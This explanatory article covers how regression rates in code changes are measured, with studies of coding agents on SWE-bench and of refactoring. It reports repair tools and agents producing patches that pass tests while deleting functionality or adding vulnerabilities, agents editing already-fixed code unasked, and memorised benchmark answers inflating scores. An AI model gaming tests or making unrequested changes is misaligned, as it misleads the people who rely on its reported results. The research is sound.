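# Regression rates in automated code modification and the reliability of automated AI research

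## What a regression is and how its rate is counted

In software engineering, a regression is a change to a program that breaks behaviour that was correct before the change. Human programmers often introduce regressions, and software teams keep large collections of automatic tests partly to catch them. A growing share of edits comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps. AI companies use these agents on their own software, including the software that trains and tests new models, so an unnoticed regression there can damage the tools the next model depends on. The seriousness of this problem depends first on the regression rate, the share of changes that are regressions. This rate is hard to determine because it varies greatly depending on what one counts.

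### A small example

Suppose a shop's website shows the average rating of each product:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return 0.0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Deleted reviews leave an empty value, `None`, in the list, and the function crashes on it. A programmer (or an agent) gets the request to skip those values and writes:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
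    kept = [r for r in ratings if r is not None]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The new version makes the requested change but drops the two lines that returned 0.0 for a product without ratings. As a result, the website now divides by zero and crashes for every new product. This is a regression because the website handled those products correctly the day before.

If the edit had left the `None` values in the sum, it would have failed at its task without breaking anything that used to work. If the function had always accepted a rating of 11 on a ten-point scale, that bug would predate the edit. If the shop decides that an unrated product should show "not yet rated" instead of 0.0, the change in behaviour is intentional. An old test that expects 0.0 will then fail, and the right response is to change the test.

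So judging whether a change in behaviour is a regression requires something outside the code: a test, a specification or a reference implementation. Programmers call this a test oracle. Refactoring is the easiest case because it means restructuring code without intending to change what it does, so any change in behaviour is unwanted.

### How changes reach a project

A version control system, today usually Git, stores each edit as a commit with its author, date and message. It can list the lines that differ between two versions, and its "blame" function shows the last commit that changed any given line. On most shared projects, contributors propose changes by grouping commits into a pull request, which others review before merging it into the main code. Continuous integration automatically runs the project's tests on every pull request. The escape rate is the share of changes that introduce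 a regression that neither review nor these tests catch before merging.

Tests do two separate jobs here. A fail-to-pass test fails before a change and should pass after it, showing that the requested work was done. A pass-to-pass test passes before and should still pass after, showing that nothing tested was broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, write this down formally. In simpler notation, let $A$ be the code before a change, $B$ the code after the developers' own patch, and $t(X)$ the result of running test $t$ on code $X$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Then

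$$\text{fail-to-pass:} \quad t(A) = 0, \quad t(B) = 1$$

$$\text{pass-to-pass:} \quad t(A) = 1, \quad t(B) = 1$$

In the shop example, the rewrite passes a fail-to-pass test that inputs the ratings 4, `None` and 2 and expects 3, but it fails a pass-to-pass test that inputs an empty list and expects 0.0.

### Counting tests that stop passing

The most direct way to count regressions is to run the pass-to-pass tests after every change and record which changes make one fail. However, intended changes in behaviour and unreliable tests can also cause failures. To avoid counting these as regressions, Pan and colleagues, who built a benchmark from the histories of 50 Python projects, first replayed the developers' own patches in order and checked that all earlier tests kept passing. They retired a test from the point where a later developer change deliberately redefined the behaviour it checked,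 and they discarded tasks whose tests gave different results on repeated runs. A test may also already fail in the code a new task starts from, because an earlier change broke it or never satisfied it. This is an inherited failure and should not be counted against the new change.

This method misses regressions in behavior that has no test, and much behavior has none. For 108 of the 300 historical changes in the benchmark, Pan and colleagues had to write tests themselves, because the original commits either changed no tests or changed them in a way that could not distinguish the correct new code from the old. If the shop's rewrite had returned 5.0 for unrated products instead of crashing, and no test covered that case, the result would have been a silent regression. A silent regression raises no error and fails no existing test, so the program runs but gives wrong results. Machine-learning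 code is especially prone to these because a training program with a mistake often still produces a model, only a worse one.

### Tracing fixes back to their causes

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, started from the other end. They waited for someone to fix a bug and then looked up which earlier change had last touched the repaired lines. The method, known as SZZ after their initials, works as follows:

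1. Find the fixes. The program searches commit messages for bug numbers and words such as "fixed", then checks each match against the bug database, for instance whether the database lists the bug as fixed. The check keeps "Updated copyrights to 2004" from counting as a repair of bug 2004.
2. Find the repaired lines. In the paper's example, the fix for bug 42233 turned revision 1.17 of the file `Foo.java` into revision 1.18. It changed lines 20 and 40 and deleted line 60.
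3. Look up the last revision to touch each of those lines. Line 20 came from revision 1.11 (12 February 2003), line 40 from revision 1.14 (23 May) and line 60 from revision 1.16 (10 June).
4. Remove impossible causes. A user reported the bug on 3 April, so the revisions of May and June cannot have produced it. Revision 1.11 remains, and SZZ labels it "fix-inducing". A revision later than the report keeps the label only if it was itself a fix, or if it is a credible cause of some other bug.

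By this count, 11.4% of revisions in the Eclipse programming environment and 41.5% in the Mozilla browser project induced a later fix. Part of that gap probably arises because Mozilla recorded proportionally more fixes (48.5% of its revisions, against 20.8% of Eclipse's), which leads the method to label more revisions as fix-inducing. In both projects, the method could link only about half of the fixed bugs (47% and 55%) to any commit.

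Researchers have since found many ways in which SZZ goes wrong. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 small artificial Git histories in which the commit that caused the bug was known. The tools failed most clearly on fixes that only add code. The repair in the shop would be such a fix, because inserting a check for an empty list changes no existing line, so `git blame` has no line to trace. In the 14 histories about omitted or deleted code whose fix only added lines, no configuration named any commit. Blame also finds only the last commit to touch a line, so when two commits each wrote half of a faulty condition, it misses the first. PyDriller, a widely used tool, was right in 161 histories, while a rule that always names the second commit in the history was right in 160. These scores do not estimate real-world accuracy, because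 artificial histories cannot show how often these situations arise in practice.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects error figures from earlier work on real projects. The choice of algorithm for comparing two versions changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Up to 15% of fixes include unrelated edits, and line-level blame finds the commit that introduced a given piece of code in only 75% to 91% of cases. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, finds that the filtering steps discard some true causes and that some fixes share no file with the commit that caused the bug. SZZ is also hard to check, because outside researchers may misjudge what caused a bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by collecting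 fixes in which the developers named the commit that caused the bug.

Two other limits of SZZ matter more for measuring regressions. SZZ does not check whether the code worked before, so it counts a function that was always wrong the same as one that a later change broke. It also counts only bugs that people noticed and fixed, which makes recent code look cleaner than old code even when it is no better.

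### Comparing interfaces

Static detection examines code without running it. A tool parses the versions before and after a change and compares the parts that other code relies on, such as function names and arguments. If a public function has disappeared or now requires an extra argument, the tool reports a breaking change. This method takes few computing resources, needs no tests, and can cover thousands of projects on the day of the change.

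Comparing interfaces gives little information about behaviour, though. The tool would flag a renamed `average_rating`, but it misses the actual regression, which leaves the name and argument unchanged. Rahman and colleagues give a similar example for a different purpose, in which changing a discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the function's structure intact but changes the price every customer pays. The method can also overcount, because the tool cannot determine whether anyone used a missing function or whether the maintainers removed it on purpose.

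### The same changes, different rates

Even with a perfect detector, the regression rate would depend on the denominator. In a hypothetical set of ten projects, each project receives nine small pull requests that change 2 files apiece and one large pull request that changes 32, for a total of 100 pull requests and 500 changed files. In eight of the projects, the large pull request breaks exactly one file.

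| Unit | With a regression | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed file | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Pull request | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| Project | 8 | 10 | 80% |

All three rates are correct. If a contributor delivered the same edits as 250 pull requests of two files each, the rate per pull request would fall from 8% to 3.2%, even though the same amount of code would be broken.

The SZZ paper contains a real example of this. Its 11.4% and 41.5% are shares of revisions, which are changes to single files. Developers usually committed several files together, and in Eclipse the commits that induced fixes averaged 7.5 files, compared with 2.6 for the others. Those averages imply that about 19% of Eclipse's commits and about 50% of Mozilla's induced a fix.

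For code written by agents, the choice of unit can reverse the result. Rahman and colleagues tracked the lines that 2,802 merged pull requests, about half of them from agents, added to 215 open-source projects, and recorded when someone first changed or deleted each line. This measures modification, not regression, since people also edit code to extend it. They compared agent and human code using a hazard ratio, which is above 1 when agent code is modified sooner than human code and below 1 when it lasts longer.

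For Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks, the ratio was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each block of consecutive added lines did. The per-line ratio is below 1 largely because of a single pull request. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all the Devin code in the study, and people had modified only 4.8% of them by the end. Without it, the per-line ratio is 1.42.

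Of those four figures, only the 1.56 is statistically distinguishable from 1 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.28). Lines in one project tend to change in the same commits, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent lines would. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed Devin's code being modified sooner. That fell to 3 once they allowed for the dependence, no more than shuffled labels produce. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference, but only 31 projects contained both kinds of code, so these comparisons could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more. The result was more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, with 42 of 44 estimates below 1.

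The reasons for the modifications are no easier to establish. One commit whose message began with "fix:" only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, but a keyword search would count it as a defect repair. After correcting for such mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of modifications repaired defects, whether the code came from humans, Devin or supervised agents. An earlier study by Xia and Miller had found more corrective work on agent code, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. Re-running that design on the new data gave hazard ratios of 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from language models, neither clearly different from 1. This evidence doesn't settle whether agent code needs more repair than human code.

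### Why the rate matters for AI development

Agents now write most of the code at some AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with AI as without it.

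The 80% covers lines merged to production. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that such percentages depend heavily on what is counted and do not convert into a known speed-up. The scripts excluded from the 80% matter a good deal for regressions, because experiments often run on such code.

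Google's figure is similar. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a figure that covers research work more broadly. That is closer to automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments and judge the results used to improve AI.

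If an engineer merges eight times as much code and the regression rate per line stays the same, the engineer also introduces eight times as many regressions per day. To keep that number at its 2024 level, the rate per line would have to fall to an eighth of what it was, or the checks before merging would have to catch far more regressions. Human reviewers will struggle to do the extra checking, since Anthropic says their reviews have already become a bottleneck.

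## Fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

When reviewers cannot keep up with the changes, teams have to rely more on tests. But many wrong fixes pass the tests, so researchers distinguish plausible patches, which pass all available tests, from correct patches, which do what the program's users and maintainers want on every input, including untested ones. A plausible patch can be incorrect because it fixes only part of the bug, or because it fixes the bug but causes a regression that no test covers.

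### An overfitted patch

Suppose a bank's program refuses to let customers withdraw their whole balance:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    return balance - amount
```

The correct fix replaces `>=` with `>`. The project has two tests. Withdrawing 30 from 100 should leave 70 (a pass-to-pass test), and withdrawing 50 from 50 should leave 0 (a fail-to-pass test). At least two wrong fixes also pass both:

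| Fix | 30 from 100 | 50 from 50 | 80 from 50 | 20 from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace `>=` with `>` | 70 | 0 | refused | 0 |
| Delete the check | 70 | 0 | **−30** | 0 |
| Add `and amount != 50` to the condition | 70 | 0 | refused | **refused** |

Deleting the check lets anyone overdraw, which the original code prevented, so the deletion is a regression. The special case for 50 fixes the bug only for that amount, and it also lets a customer with a balance of 30 withdraw 50. A new test that tries to withdraw 80 from a balance of 50 would expose the deletion but not the special case. Researchers call both patches overfitted, a term from statistics for a model that matches its training examples but fails on new ones.

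### How often human fixes are wrong

For a human baseline, Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, measured how often programmers' small changes and bug fixes cause new faults. An earlier version of their study, *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, describes the data and says that an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong prompted the work. The data came from one subsystem of 5ESS, Lucent Technologies' telephone switching system. The subsystem had nearly two million lines of code, and developers had changed it through 31,884 modification requests in about a decade. Purushothaman and Perry counted a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered the same lines, much as SZZ does.

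By this count, fewer than 4% of one-line changes were faulty, with rates of about 2% for inserted lines and nearly 5% for modified ones. The rate rose with the size of the change, to roughly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines. By the same count, nearly 40% of bug fixes of all sizes led to further bugs.

That 40% is probably too high as a rate for all fixes. It appears to come from lines that developers changed at least twice, which leaves out every fix that nobody changed again. The method also counts the first fix as faulty when the second only completed it or removed a bug that predated both. Purushothaman and Perry considered the older-bug explanation and rejected it after looking at a sample. On the other hand, their method misses any fault that a change causes elsewhere in the program, and Lucent inspected its code more carefully than many companies do.

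*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The figure was 39% for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Developers who had never worked on the files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a practitioner's summary of the study, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, data corruption or security problems.

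All of these fixes got past whatever testing and review the projects used, so the figures resemble an escape rate. They include fixes that failed to repair the bug, so they are not regression rates. They also come from some of the hardest code to change. Wu, who built a tool to deal with bad kernel patches, gives a lower figure of about 6% for Linux kernel patches in general.

### Repair tools before language models

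GenProg, a 2009 program that repairs C code automatically, needed only the source code and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It made variants of the program by deleting statements or copying existing ones elsewhere, without writing new ones, and made most of these changes near the lines that the failing test ran. It tested each variant, kept those that passed the most tests, altered and recombined them, and stopped when one passed every test. In the largest evaluation, its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs.

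*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined those patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 listed bugs, 36 of which were actually deliberate changes in functionality. For 37 of the 55 supposedly fixed bugs, none of the patches was even plausible. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which signals a normal end, and had not checked its output. The other 18 bugs had plausible patches, but for 16 of them the patches were wrong.

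Most of the plausible patches removed functionality, like deleting the check in the bank example. GenProg produced 110 plausible patches, often several per bug, and 104 were equivalent to deleting a line or block of code or inserting an early return or exit. Some of these removed features that users wanted, and others opened new security holes such as buffer overflows. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg on both counts.

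GenProg's search had little to indicate whether it was getting closer to a real repair. For most of the bugs, the unrepaired program failed only one test, so a variant could score higher only by passing every test. This made the search close to random, and a deletion that silences the failing test is easy to find by chance.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting by giving repair tools one set of tests and grading their patches with another, independent set. GenProg and a similar tool rarely raised the share of independent tests that a program passed. If the program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. Novice programmers also overfitted, and their patches were no better than the tools'.

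### Coding agents and SWE-bench

Language models can write code that appears nowhere in the original program, so they can produce correct fixes that GenProg could not. Most of the evidence on how often they do so comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the developers resolved it. The benchmark then runs fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that the agent has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of professional developers.

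Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked the 877 plausible patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers' pull request modified. Wang and colleagues first ran each project's whole test suite, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of these patches, for the web framework Django, was supposed to restore an old format for encoding session data. It passed the benchmark's tests, but Django's existing function for decoding the old format could not read the result.

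PatchDiff compares the agent's patch with the developers' patch to find errors that no existing test covers. A language model reads both patches and writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch to filter out unreliable tests. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the plausible patches, and the developers' full test suite had missed most of these differences.

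A case in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, closely resembles the bank example. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated, it rejected ordinary points too. In that mode, the function that extracts the imaginary part returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even when its value is zero. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The agent made SymPy skip the check in that mode. Both changes passed the benchmark's tests, but the agent's also let imaginary coordinates through.

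A difference in behaviour is not always an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 were regressions like the one in SymPy and 6 were partial fixes. Of the 77 differences, 21 came from the agent changing behaviour that the developers had left alone, and only 4 from the agent leaving out a change that the developers had made.

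From this sample they estimated that about 11% of all plausible patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' success rates by a little over six percentage points. If the 51 undecided patches were all wrong too, the estimate would rise to about 31%. The result of an earlier manual audit, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), falls within that range. It found that 12.5% of an older agent's passing fixes on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete. The agent was SWE-Agent with GPT-4.

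These numbers can't be compared directly with the 14.8% to 24.4% that Yin and colleagues found for humans. The human errors had survived review and reached users of operating systems, while the agents' errors were in unreviewed patches to Python projects. The researchers also had a known good fix to compare those patches with.

### What maintainers would accept

The people who maintain a project can judge a patch without relying on its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 pull requests from five models. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates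 by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to resolve the issue, broke other code, or fell short on style and quality, and many rejections were only for style and quality. METR's result therefore measures how often plausible patches need more work, and the share with wrong behaviour must be smaller than the share rejected. The agents also had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

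### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also reject correct fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description. For instance, one test for the code checker Pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

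METR had found much less evidence of tests rejecting correct patches. The maintainers in its study looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. The results are compatible because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often fail, where flawed tests are most likely to turn up. Also, a patch that fails a flawed test may still be wrong.

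OpenAI's other reason was that the answers were in the models' training data. The SWE-bench projects are public, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the published fix can produce the name an unfair test requires, so higher scores partly reflected memorization.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Later in 2026, after model scores on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, the company audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were again too strict, and others were weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

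### The same wrong patch in every run

Running an agent several times and comparing the results can reveal errors that happen by chance, but a model can also fail the same task every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its runs passed the tests. It submitted a patch and failed in all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks, as did Llama 4 Maverick on 33, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4.

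These patches were not plausible, since they failed the benchmark's tests. Outside a benchmark, a team often has no test for the change it requested and sees only that the agent delivered something. Comparing runs doesn't reveal the error either, because the wrong patches for a task tended to resemble one another. Mehta's main comparison, with patches for unrelated tasks, is weak evidence of this, since any two attempts at the same issue will probably edit the same function. But these wrong patches were also more alike than those on tasks where a model failed every time and submitted a patch in only some runs.

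In one task, the astronomy library Astropy silently converts a certain kind of array when a user adds it to a table. The right fix removes the conversion, but Claude kept it and added a warning in all five runs. A majority vote over those runs would have chosen the wrong fix. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way.

Faulty tests may explain some of these failures, given what OpenAI found, but they cannot explain most of GPT-5's 19 tasks. There were only 8 tasks that no model solved, so other models solved at least 11 of the 19 at least once, although memory of the published fixes may have helped.

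Mehta also tried telling GPT-5 to write a failing test before editing any code. Its success rate barely changed (44.4% before, 44.0% after), and the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell only from 19 to 16. An agent that has misunderstood the issue is likely to write a test that contains the same misunderstanding.

In a further experiment on 10 tasks, Mehta applied the correct fix in advance and then gave the agents the original bug report. Although no change was needed, the agents edited the code in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. An unnecessary edit may be harmless, but it risks introducing a regression into working code.

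### Security holes behind passing tests

Ordinary tests are especially likely to miss security flaws, because these appear only when someone supplies hostile input. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable runs. They scanned the patches that passed the functional checks with Bandit, which looks for insecure patterns in Python code, and with a scoring rule that flags places where user input can reach a dangerous operation. The scans found 252 suspected flaws, and manual review confirmed 170 of them, including 39 in which the agent had added a partial defence.

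In one task, a program built a shell command from outside input, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs and passed.

Of the 170 failures, 52 are comparable to regressions because the agent's work created a vulnerability that the original code did not have, for example by writing a password or signing key directly into the program. Some of these vulnerabilities were in extra files that several of the agent systems produced, such as build scripts and configuration files. In 82 of the other failures, the agent left out a protection that the task called for, and in 36 it added one that an attacker could get around.

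Four of the seven systems divided the work among specialized agents. Of the 115 confirmed failures from these systems, at least 87 got past a reviewing agent. In a task about reading files, the planning agent's plan did not restrict users to a safe directory, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result because the requested feature worked. The sample contains only flaws that survived to the end, so it does not show how many others the reviewers caught.

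The study is better evidence of how these flawed fixes pass the tests than of how common they are. Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks because earlier rounds had suggested they would reveal certain kinds of failure, so the 16.5% rate (170 of 1,030) is not an estimate of how often such failures occur in general. The study also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than the agents companies use now.

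### Would better tests solve the problem?

Some of these wrong patches show only that the tests were poor. Wang and colleagues caught 68 wrong patches just by running tests the projects already had, and any team can do the same.

Better tests alone do not lead to better patches, however. When Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong GenProg patch, and reran GenProg on those bugs, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could seldom express a correct fix. A later tool with a wider range of edits could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Current agents do not have this limitation, so a stricter test can lead them to a correct fix. But if an agent sees the tests and revises its patch until they pass, those tests are no longer independent evidence that the patch is right.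 The team then needs tests that the agent has not seen. Smith and colleagues graded patches with a separate set of tests for the same reason.

Good tests are also hard to write without knowing the correct fix. PatchDiff compares a patch with the developers' own fix, which doesn't exist yet for a new bug. Wang and colleagues tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 of the patches. Neither revealed any differences in behaviour, while PatchDiff revealed differences in 56 of the 133. The two generators mostly failed because of practical problems, such as crashes and missing database setups, so newer tools may do much better.

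A stricter test suite can also do harm if it enforces details that nobody asked for, as in the Pylint task. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether 51 of the patches were wrong, even though they had tests that showed exactly how the agent's version differed from the developers' version. Someone has to decide what the program should do before anyone can write a test for such a case.

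## Refactoring and the preservation of behaviour

The old version of a program defines what the refactored version should do, but the two cannot match in every respect because refactoring deliberately changes the code's internal structure. A claim that a refactoring preserved behaviour therefore has to specify which inputs and which visible effects it covers.

### What counts as the same behaviour

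Let $P$ be the program before the change, $P'$ the program after it, $I$ the set of inputs that matter, and $O$ an observer that picks out the effects that count. The refactoring preserves behaviour if

$$O(P(i)) = O(P'(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in I$$

Whether a rewrite counts as preserving behaviour can depend on the choice of $I$. The faulty rewrite of `average_rating` gives the same result as the original for every list of numbers except the empty one.

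*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) treats other code that calls the program as the observer of its behaviour. The same calling code, run unchanged against the original and refactored versions, must get the same return values, printed output, exceptions and visible changes of state. A refactored version that does not compile fails automatically. The comparison covers only public methods that exist in both versions, so renaming a public method can pass even though it breaks any outside program that uses the old name.

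Some effects are hard to classify:

- **Timing.** Most definitions ignore running time, and speed is often the reason for the change. But a caller with a time limit will notice a slower version, and developers do report performance problems as bugs.
- **Floating-point order.** Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum matters. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. The difference is harmless in a product rating, but a program that checks whether the total equals 0.6 will take a different branch.
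- **Error messages.** New wording rarely bothers a human reader, but it can break a script that searches the logs for the old wording.
- **Undocumented behaviour.** In the data system Apache Hive, a developer changed the type of a variable that held a timestamp. A later bug fix restored the old type, with a comment that the old hash code was needed for backward compatibility. A hash code is a number computed from a value, often to decide where to store it, so stored data can come to depend on the exact numbers.

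The Hive case shows why no fixed list of effects is enough. Whether a change is a regression depends on what users rely on, which the person refactoring often does not know.

### Which refactorings precede bugs

In *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues (2012) looked for refactorings that preceded bug fixes in three Java projects. A tool listed refactorings by comparing 63 successive releases, and students confirmed 12,922 of them. The researchers then used the SZZ algorithm to find the changes that had induced later fixes, and estimated that refactoring likely induced about 15% of the fixes. The types most likely to induce bugs rearranged inheritance, through which a class takes over methods from a parent class. One of these was Pull Up Method, which moves a method from a class to its parent.

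In this design, the refactoring and the bug-inducing change only had to affect the same class between the same two releases, so they could come from different commits. Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, repeated the study on 103 projects and matched individual commits. They compared groups by their odds, meaning the number of commits that induced a fix divided by the number that did not. For the build tool Apache Ant, the ratio of the odds with and without refactoring was

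$$\frac{187 / 1981}{288 / 11823} \approx 3.9$$

This measure counts a refactoring if it touched the same file as the bug. When Di Penta and colleagues required it to touch the same lines, the ratio for Ant fell to 1.6. Across the 100 projects they added, the median fell from 2.13 to 1.13, and only 28 projects still had a statistically significant difference. Commits with refactorings are also larger, and larger commits lead to more fixes, but refactoring still roughly doubled the odds of a fix after adjusting for size.

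The ratio varied widely between types of refactoring. It was 2.07 for Extract Subclass, which splits part of a class into a new child class, and 0.54 for renaming a method. Pull Up Method, which was among the worst types in the earlier study, had a ratio of 1.03, indistinguishable from no effect.

Di Penta and colleagues then read 384 of the cases in which a refactoring and a later fix shared lines. They held the refactoring responsible in 147 (38%) and found no evidence of a link in the other 237:

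| Reason for finding no link | Cases |
|---|---|
| The bug was in other lines of the same commit | 74 |
| The bug was older than the refactoring | 68 |
| Refactoring or fix was mixed into other changes, often in a huge commit, and a link seemed unlikely | 95 |

Even the 38% figure overstates regressions. Only 71% of those 147 cases, or about 27% of the whole sample, involved a bug in the refactored code. In the rest, the later commit reverted the refactoring or changed the same code again. The cases were also difficult to judge, and the two people assigned to each one initially disagreed 30% of the time.

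Commit histories can make a refactoring look like the source of an older bug. Suppose a programmer moves the faulty check `amount >= balance` from the earlier bank example into a separate function without altering it. When someone later corrects the check, `git blame` shows the move as the last change to that line, so SZZ counts the harmless refactoring as the cause of the bug.

### Less buggy code after risky changes

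A study of 12 Java projects seems to contradict these results. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) examined 27,450 refactorings and found that refactored code was less likely to become buggy than unrefactored code. The odds ratio was 0.29 for single refactorings (made alone in a commit) and 0.69 for composite ones (made together with related refactorings).

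The two studies compare different things. Di Penta and colleagues asked whether commits that include a refactoring are more likely to need a fix than other commits. Ferreira and colleagues asked whether code with "smells" (signs of poor design, such as an overlong method) has fewer bugs over the years if someone refactors it. A refactoring could be risky at first and still make the code easier to change safely later. Alternatively, developers may prefer to refactor code they understand well, which would have had fewer bugs anyway. The refactorings were not assigned at random, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

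Ferreira and colleagues also conclude that single refactorings often induce bugs, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found that 5.77% of single refactorings were in code that later became buggy, compared with 1.75% of composite ones, which reverses the order of the two odds ratios. Two projects account for much of the gap. Elasticsearch supplied 736 of the 1,132 single refactorings in code that became buggy. The database Derby supplied more than half of all composite refactorings, and bugs followed almost none of Derby's. Without these two projects, the rates are 3.4% for single refactorings and 2.4% for composite ones, and in five of the 12 projects the composite rate is higher.

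"Induce" is also a strong word for what was measured. About 19 further changes to the same code typically came between a refactoring and the bug report, and any of them could have caused the bug. Researchers checked 1,477 of the bug reports by hand and judged that only 35% described actual bugs.

### Why refactoring tools make mistakes

Development environments such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA offer refactorings as menu commands, which should remove human error. The tool first checks whether the command applies to the selected code, and the user then enters details such as a new name. The tool checks the planned edit against the rest of the program before changing the code. Make Static, for example, changes a method that belongs to an object so that callers can use it without an object. The tool should reject the edit if a child class has its own version of the method, because Java does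 not allow child classes to override static methods.

These checks are called preconditions, and nobody has a complete list of them for a language like Java. According to *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025), Tokuda and Batory showed that the preconditions proposed by Opdyke, an early researcher in the field, do not guarantee that behaviour stays the same. Each new language feature can also interact with every existing refactoring. *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 518 bugs in three Java tools. Most made the tool crash or produce code that did not compile, which a developer notices at once, but 66 changed the program's behaviour. Of the 518 bugs, incorrect precondition checks caused 62 and incorrect edits caused 165.

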